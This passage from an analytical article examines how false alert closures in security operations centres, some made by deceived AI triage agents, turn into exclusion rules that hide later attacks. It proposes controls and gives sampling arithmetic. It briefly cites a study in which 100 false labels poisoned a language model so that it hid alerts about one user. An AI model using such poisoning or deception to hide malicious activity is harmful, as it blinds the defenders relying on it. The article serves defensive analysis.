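| Pietraszek | None | Readable rules that discard alerts | Some, through the software's own errors |
| Newsome and colleagues; Perdisci and colleagues | Misleading worm traffic | Signatures that block traffic | Later copies of the worm |
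| Karlsen and Eilertsen | 100 false labels | The weights of a language model | All the test alerts about Alice |
| Wilson | One altered item of evidence | Nothing lasting | Not tested |
| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* | None | Nothing lasting | Not tested |

Multiplying the results together wouldn't give an answer, because a deceived agent may close a case for a reason that the tuning software ignores, or an engineer may reject the rule. Stellar Cyber's memory test has a similar limitation, because it stored only corrections that were meant to be right.

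A complete experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers record eight weeks of activity in a test company and stage attacks at known times. The first four weeks provide the closed cases and the last four the test. (The recordings in the October benchmark cover only four or five days.)
2. They prepare several versions of the case history. In one, every disposition is correct. In another, they change the disposition of one attack from true positive to false positive and add a plausible reason. A third contains three such changes, and a fourth uses the verdicts of an ordinary triage agent.
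3. They give each version to several kinds of tuning software, including one that recommends exclusions, one that lowers severities and an agent that reads comments.
4. Security engineers approve or reject the proposed rules. They see what they would see at work and don't know which history a rule came from.
5. The researchers install the approved rules and replay the last four weeks. Some of the later attacks use the same account or machine as the false closure and others don't. A second replay without any derived rules shows which attacks the SIEM would otherwise have caught.
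6. They correct the false dispositions, run the tuning software again and check which of the installed rules it changes or removes.

The researchers would edit the dispositions directly, so they wouldn't have to create deceptive evidence or fool anyone into closing a case. A separate study could measure how often deception produces a false closure.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

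| | Correct closures | One false closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case histories | 140 | 140 |
| Software proposes a rule that covers the attacker's account | 20 | 90 |
| An engineer approves the rule | 15 | 60 |
| A later attack opens no case because of the rule | 7 | 21 |

In this example, one false closure raises the share of hidden attacks from 5% to 15%. With 140 histories in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The middle rows show why most false closures do not lead to a hidden attack. The engineers reject a third of the rules that follow from a false closure, and most of the rules they approve do not hide the later attack, perhaps because another detection rule catches it.

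The researchers need the column for correct closures because a rule can hide an attack even when every disposition behind it was right. Without that column, they would attribute all 21 hidden attacks to the false closure instead of 14.

The 140 histories also have to be really different from one another. All the attack alerts in the October benchmark's main test came from a single recorded campaign, and an exclusion that hides one alert from a scan will probably hide the next hundred too. The researchers could vary the accounts, machines and timing of the attacks between histories, and count each history once, however many alerts it contains.

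The sixth step may well give the least reassuring result, because correcting a disposition doesn't remove an exclusion already in a Sentinel query. The researchers should therefore replay the attacks again after the correction and count how many still don't open a case.

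## What determines how much a false closure can hide

Until someone runs such an experiment, a SOC can at least compare the designs. The table covers the main documented systems and the exclusions customers wrote by hand during the 3CX attack.

| Case | Closures needed | Breadth | Who approves | Expires? | Hidden alerts still visible? | What could contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
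| Sentinel recommendation | Two in Microsoft's example | One entity in one rule | The engineer who edits the rule | No | Raw logs only | Running the query with the filter reversed |
| Insight Trainer | 60 days of resolutions | Everyone the rule covers | An engineer | No | Signals, for two years | Recalculated scores; confirmed attacks that still open insights |
| Detection-as-code runbook | One, with a comment | One user on one machine in the example | Two reviewers, or three if the risk is high | Only if temporary | Raw logs only | A reopened case that leads to the change |
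| AWS Security Incident Response | Not published | A finding type, usually with conditions | The customer, once, for the whole feature | No | In GuardDuty, for 90 days | A sample of archived findings |
| LimaCharlie demonstration | None | Whatever the agent writes | The author of the prompt, in advance | Optional | No | A simulated attack on the same machine |
| Elastic's triage agents | One similar case | Whatever the model considers similar | An analyst, with one click per alert | After 30 days, unless a new closure renews it | Yes, as cases | New evidence in the next investigation |
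| 3CX exclusions | A verdict many analysts shared | From one rule to the whole application | The customer's own staff | Not documented | Depends on the product | Other vendors' alerts; 3CX's confirmation |

A system that needs only one closure can do less damage than one that analyses 60 days of them. Elastic's agents may rely on a single earlier case, but every new alert still gives an analyst something to investigate. Insight Trainer uses far more evidence, but a single severity cut affects the whole company and has no end date. The number of closures required mostly affects how hard it is for an attacker to obtain a rule, while the factors in the last three columns determine how long the attacker can use it. If an exclusion hides one of the attacker's alerts a week, it will hide about 13 before a 90-day expiry, but 156 if it stays in place for three years.

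A rule's breadth depends on whether an attacker can make his activity fit the condition, and is hard to judge from the number of machines the rule covers. Dhananjeyan and U found that a program without special rights could satisfy 64.1% of the Sigma exclusions that name a file path just by choosing a filename. Another 33.0% named a protected system folder, so an attacker would first need the privileges to write there. An exclusion for one filename in any folder can therefore be more useful to an attacker than an exclusion for an entire protected folder.

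### How little a few harmless closures prove

Sentinel recommended excluding the port scanner after two false-positive closures. Suppose a fraction r of the alerts about that scanner come from attacks, and analysts always judge correctly. The chance that n independent alerts contain no attack is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the attack rate at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

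```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Closures, none of them an attack | 95% upper bound on the attack rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Two closures are thus compatible with an attack rate of up to 78%. The scanner still probably doesn't belong to an intruder, because Yang and colleagues traced only about 0.01% of a SOC's alerts to true attacks. But that low rate makes an alert very likely to be harmless before anyone opens it, and the two closures add almost no further evidence.

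A team would need about 30,000 closures without an attack to lower the upper bound to 0.01%. No team will wait for that many, and a team that knows why the alert fires doesn't have to. A scan schedule that matches the times and targets of both alerts is much better evidence than the number of closures.

### When sixty closures prove nothing

The formula holds only if analysts recognise every attack. If they recognise only a fraction s, the upper bound must be divided by s. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict from the AI recognised 54% of the attacks. At that rate, 60 harmless closures give an upper bound of 9% instead of 5%. If an attacker has an explanation that fools analysts every time, s is zero and no number of harmless closures gives an upper bound.

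Honest analysts can end up in the same position if they all rely on one mistaken reason, as many did with 3CX's valid signature. An endpoint security product's report that it has mitigated a threat may be another such reason. According to The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026), Intezer, which triages alerts for its customers, scanned the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 machines with an active infection. The endpoint product had already reported 51% of these as mitigated.

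An analyst who trusts that report will close the alert and write down a sensible reason. She would have been wrong about roughly 1,300 of these machines, and so would 60 colleagues who trusted the same report. Intezer sells this kind of investigation and probably didn't pick the alerts at random, so the 51% may not apply elsewhere.

The reliability of an AI model's confidence also depends on what its input contains. The Hacker News describes new "decision models" that return a probability instead of text, so a SOC could, for example, close every alert with a benign probability above 0.97. At a score of 0.97, a well-calibrated model is right about 97% of the time across alerts that look alike. If its input contains only "malware detected, threat quarantined, low severity", alerts about active infections get the same score as the rest.

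Sixty correct closures can also mislead, because they all come from before the exclusion existed. The March alerts are not a representative sample of what the scanner would do if an intruder took it over in June. The intruder may even choose the scanner because he has read the detection rule and knows the scanner is exempt.

### How many hidden alerts to review

After a rule takes effect, a reviewer can look for mistakes by sampling the alerts it suppresses. If she reviews a random fraction p of them, the chance that her sample includes at least one of k malicious alerts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten malicious alerts, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 30% sample has a 97% chance.

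She also has to recognise a malicious alert when she sees one. The table uses the 54% from Bono's trial for this in two ways. In the third column, she has a separate 54% chance of recognising each malicious alert she sees. In the last column, all ten alerts have the same cover story, which she either sees through every time or believes every time.

| Share reviewed | Sample includes an attack alert | She recognises one, if her chances are independent | She recognises one, if all ten share a cover story |
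| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 24% | 22% |
| 30% | 97% | 83% | 52% |

With a shared cover story, a reviewer would reach only 54% even if she reviewed every alert. Past a certain point, she gains more by checking an independent record for each sampled alert than by enlarging the sample.

A larger sample also takes longer to review. OPSWAT's *Investigation Runbooks*, written for analysts who use the company's network monitoring product, allow 10 to 15 minutes for the first triage of a critical alert. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing 5% of 1,000 suppressed alerts takes 12.5 hours, and reviewing 30% takes 75 hours.

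A single sampling rate for all rules also works badly for narrow ones. Suppose the exclusion for Jack's desktop hides 12 alerts a month, three of them caused by an intruder. A 5% sample has a 14% chance of including at least one of those three, whereas an analyst could review all 12 alerts in three hours. A sensible plan is to review every alert that a narrow rule hides and a fixed number, perhaps 20, from each broad one.

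### What a low reversal rate means

*AI Decision Review Guidelines*, from the same collection as the detection-as-code runbook, recommends daily spot checks on a small random sample of alerts that the AI closed by itself, weekly reviews of particular alert types, and a review after every significant incident. Analysts record why they overrode a decision and what the AI missed. The team tracks the "Auto-Closed Alert Reversal Rate", the share of automatic closures that people overturned.

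The formula for small samples also applies here. If reviewers check 50 closures in a month and reverse none, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. If the AI closed 5,000 alerts that month, almost 300 of those closures could still be wrong. This bound again assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any wrong closures among the 50 they checked.

The reversal rate can also fall because exclusions remove errors from the sample. Suppose the AI wrongly closes an alert about svc-backup every week, and reviewers occasionally catch the mistake. When software turns those closures into an exclusion, the alerts stop and reviewers have no closures to reverse. The rate improves even though the SOC now sees less. Reviewers can avoid this by adding events that match exclusions to the daily sample.

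The *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* suggests another measure, rollback frequency, or how often a team reverts its tuning changes. A low figure could mean that the changes were good or that nobody reconsidered them. The second explanation is at least plausible for the Sigma rules, since Dhananjeyan and U found that 86% of the rules whose exclusions ever changed ended up narrower than they began.

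The guidelines' main method for teaching the AI a reviewer's corrections is to edit the files it reads, including a list of common benign alerts and a whitelist. A correction from "malicious" to "harmless scanner" can therefore add a lasting exception based on one review, so the exception needs the same checks as any other derived rule.

### Confirming a closure before it counts

A SOC can also try to keep false closures from becoming evidence. Drawing on the 3CX attack, *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) argues that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert. For derived rules, an easier option is to let analysts close alerts as they do now but require more evidence before software may use a closure.

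OPSWAT makes the same distinction between closing an alert and tuning a rule. It advises analysts to tune only when they have confirmed the same harmless pattern several times, understand where the noise comes from, and can exclude the pattern without losing true positives. Otherwise, it advises them to close the alert as benign and "Keep the rule live."

OPSWAT also tells analysts to record observations instead of assumptions. Its example is a note that the connection went to Amazon's CloudFront network and that the user agent, the name a program gives itself, matched the company's update client. The note is useful partly because it shows how weak the evidence is. Anyone can rent space on CloudFront, and an intruder's program can give itself any name. A reviewer can tell from the note, but not from a bare "false positive", what evidence is missing, such as the update client's own log.

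Independent confirmation has to come from a source the attacker couldn't have influenced, such as a phone call to a known number, the schedule of approved changes, or a memory scan like Intezer's. A second opinion on the same logs is weaker. The triage agent AIDA, for example, has a component that challenges each verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports 31 cases in which the challenge correctly reversed the first verdict. In all 31, the agent had been about to escalate a harmless alert, so the reversals removed false alarms but none caught an attack that the agent had wrongly dismissed.

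Missing records can also lead to a false closure. Antipov notes that if a network log never arrived, an agent can't know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server. A closure based on "no suspicious connections found" should count only if someone has checked that the log was complete for that period.

Confirming every closure would defeat the purpose of fast triage, but confirming only the closures a proposed rule is based on is practical. For the port scanner, that might take two phone calls. It takes more work when the system's owner is hard to find, and companies that don't record approved changes may have nothing to check the closures against.

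### Minimum counts and narrow conditions

Requiring a minimum number of closures before software can propose an exclusion forces an attacker to repeat the deception. If the minimum is five, a weekly scanner has to trigger five alerts first, which delays the exclusion by a month and gives the SOC a few extra alerts to triage.

The closures used to support a rule have to be independent, with different analysts, different days and different evidence. Closures that cite an earlier closure shouldn't count. Closures an AI made alone shouldn't count either, because ten closures by the same model aren't ten independent judgments. Such closures are becoming more common. Elastic's SOC, for example, decided to let AI close 12% of its cases by itself after examining the AI's accuracy at each confidence level.

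Requiring unrelated cases conflicts with keeping a rule's scope narrow. Ten alerts about one program on one server are usually related, because they have the same cause, owner and explanation. Software that must find ten unrelated cases will find them more easily by drawing on many servers, and the resulting exclusion will cover all those servers. A SOC could resolve the conflict by requiring many unrelated closures for wide rules, and one independent confirmation plus an expiry date for narrow ones.

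Practical 365 illustrates the drawback of narrow scope with a customer whose ServiceNow software triggered an incident during every nightly backup. The exclusion could have named the backup command, the server, the software and its version. The consultant left out the version because the exclusion would have stopped matching after the next upgrade.

That is convenient, but the exclusion would also cover a tampered update like 3CX's. If the exclusion included the version, the alert would return after each upgrade, which is when someone should look at the program again. That would mean four short investigations a year for software that changes quarterly, but an unmanageable number for a browser that updates every few weeks on 2,000 laptops.

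### Second approvers, replays and expiry dates

A second approver is useful if she knows something the first didn't. Suppose each approver catches half of all bad exclusions. If their judgements are independent, together they catch 75%. If both read the same convincing comment, the figure may stay close to 50%. The second approver should therefore check a different source, or at least reopen one of the cases herself.

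Analysts in Bono's trial were less careful with emails the AI called harmless, and every proposed exclusion also comes with the message that the activity is harmless. Practical 365 acknowledges that a pipeline with approvals adds a lot of overhead and isn't feasible for every organisation. In a team of two, the person who approves an exclusion probably also closed the cases behind it.

Replaying a known attack tests the changed rule without relying on anyone's judgment of the old closures. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement* also recommends testing what rules actually detect, because coverage maps generated automatically may be based on the rules' names.

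Replays take time to prepare, so teams should start with techniques that only one rule covers, since no other rule would detect them if that one failed. In the Sigma collection, 84 of the 329 attack techniques have only one rule each. Maintainers apparently don't treat these rules with extra care. Dhananjeyan and U found no sign that exclusions in them lasted less time than exclusions in other rules.

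An expiry date forces a new decision when the attacker's explanation may no longer hold. Practical 365 recommends reviewing exclusions every three months and reports that reviewers often find that the behaviour has changed or that the user or machine is gone. For a company with 200 exclusions, four reviews a year at 15 minutes per exclusion take 200 hours, and a tired reviewer might instead renew all 200 in an afternoon. If the exclusions lapse without review, any activity that is still happening raises an alert again, and an analyst investigates only that activity.

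### Tracing a rule to its source cases

All of these controls can fail, so a team also needs a way to withdraw a rule when it learns that a closure was false. When the tuning software writes a rule, it can store the numbers of the cases it used with the rule. The team can then look up the rules based on a particular case, or the cases behind a particular rule.

An investigator who discovers an old mistake usually starts from the case, so she needs a link from the case to the rule. Jewitt's automation at Elastic creates one by putting a link to the case in the tuning request, then adding a comment to the case that links to the request. When the investigator reopens the case, she can see that someone asked for a rule change because of it. If the request also links to the change that engineers made, she can find the exclusion in a minute.

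The link has to be attached to each excluded value, not to the rule as a whole. Dhananjeyan and U give the example of a Sigma rule that detects attempts to read passwords from Windows memory. In November 2021, the maintainer added the program taskhostw.exe to the rule's list of exceptions. The only recorded reason was "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora". Dhananjeyan and U found that 31% of all narrowing similarly added a value to an existing list, which comparisons of the rules' structure don't detect. Someone who wants to remove one value years later has to know why it is there and whether the reason still applies.

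Sentinel users can keep such records in a watchlist, a table stored outside the detection rule. In Microsoft's example, the rule looks up excluded addresses in a watchlist. A team could add columns for the source cases, the status and the expiry date, and change the lookup accordingly:

```
let allowlist = _GetWatchlist('ipallowlist')
    | where Status == 'active' and todatetime(Expires) > now()
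    | project IPAddress;
```

To withdraw an exclusion, the investigator searches the `SourceCases` column for the case number and changes the status to "suspended", without editing the query. However, several rules can share one watchlist, so a false closure under one rule can hide activity from all of them. Analysts can also add exceptions without editing the rule, which Microsoft counts as an advantage, but this may bypass the engineer who would have questioned them. Giving each rule its own watchlist avoids the first problem, and restricting write access avoids the second.

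Suppose an exclusion rests on five closures and an investigator finds that one was an attack. Deleting the exclusion only if a majority of closures turn out to be wrong would be a mistake. If the other four used the same explanation, they are now doubtful too. The team should:

1. Suspend the exclusion, so that new alerts appear.
2. Search the stored logs for everything the exclusion hid while it was active.
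3. Recheck the other four closures against an independent source.
4. Correct the false dispositions before the tuning software runs again.

Insight Trainer bases a severity cut on 60 days of resolutions, so one wrong label is a reason to recalculate the recommendation with the corrected data. When a triage agent has used a closure as precedent, the team also has to find the later closures that relied on it. Elastic's agents link to matching cases in their comments, which helps an investigator trace those closures.

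The case numbers take almost no storage, but the evidence takes more because the team must keep the cases and logs for as long as the rule lasts. If an exclusion stays in place for three years and the team keeps logs for only one, the search in step 2 can't cover the first two years.

### Whether strict controls bring back the overload

The obvious objection to all these controls is that teams tune their rules because they already have too many alerts. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 security professionals, who reported an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day and said 63% went unhandled. Antipov, who cites the survey, notes that these figures are self-reported, not measured. AWS, on its security blog, calls alert fatigue the primary reason people ignore security tools, and advises customers to suppress a finding once they have investigated it and found it expected.

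The objection is strong. A SOC with those figures handles about 1,110 of its 3,000 alerts, or 37%. If tuning removes 1,500 harmless alerts, the SOC can handle 74% of the rest. If analysts picked alerts at random, they would be twice as likely to see an attack alert that remained in the queue. On average, they would see more attack alerts even if tuning also hid a third of them. That average is less reassuring if attackers can make their alerts fall in the hidden third.

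The SOC could then spend a tenth of its capacity on the hidden alerts. It would handle 67% of the visible queue instead of 74%, still far above the 37% it handled before. Its analysts would review 111 of the 1,500 hidden alerts a day, or 7.4%. If ten of the 1,500 were malicious, the analysts would have a 54% chance of drawing at least one.

Checking a rule when it is created takes even less time, because the team does it once per rule rather than once per alert. Suppose the team spends an hour confirming the closures, reading the condition and replaying an attack. If the rule removes 20 alerts a day that take three minutes each, it saves that hour on the first day. A rule that removes two such alerts a month takes ten months to save an hour.

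Exclusions backed by the least evidence tend to save the least work. Two closures in 14 days, as in Sentinel's example, amount to about 52 alerts a year, which take less than three hours to triage at three minutes each. If nobody has an hour to check such an exclusion, the SOC can keep closing the alerts by hand. Noisy detection rules, which cause most of the overload, produce enough alerts to justify checking an exclusion carefully, and the exclusion hides enough of them to sample afterwards.
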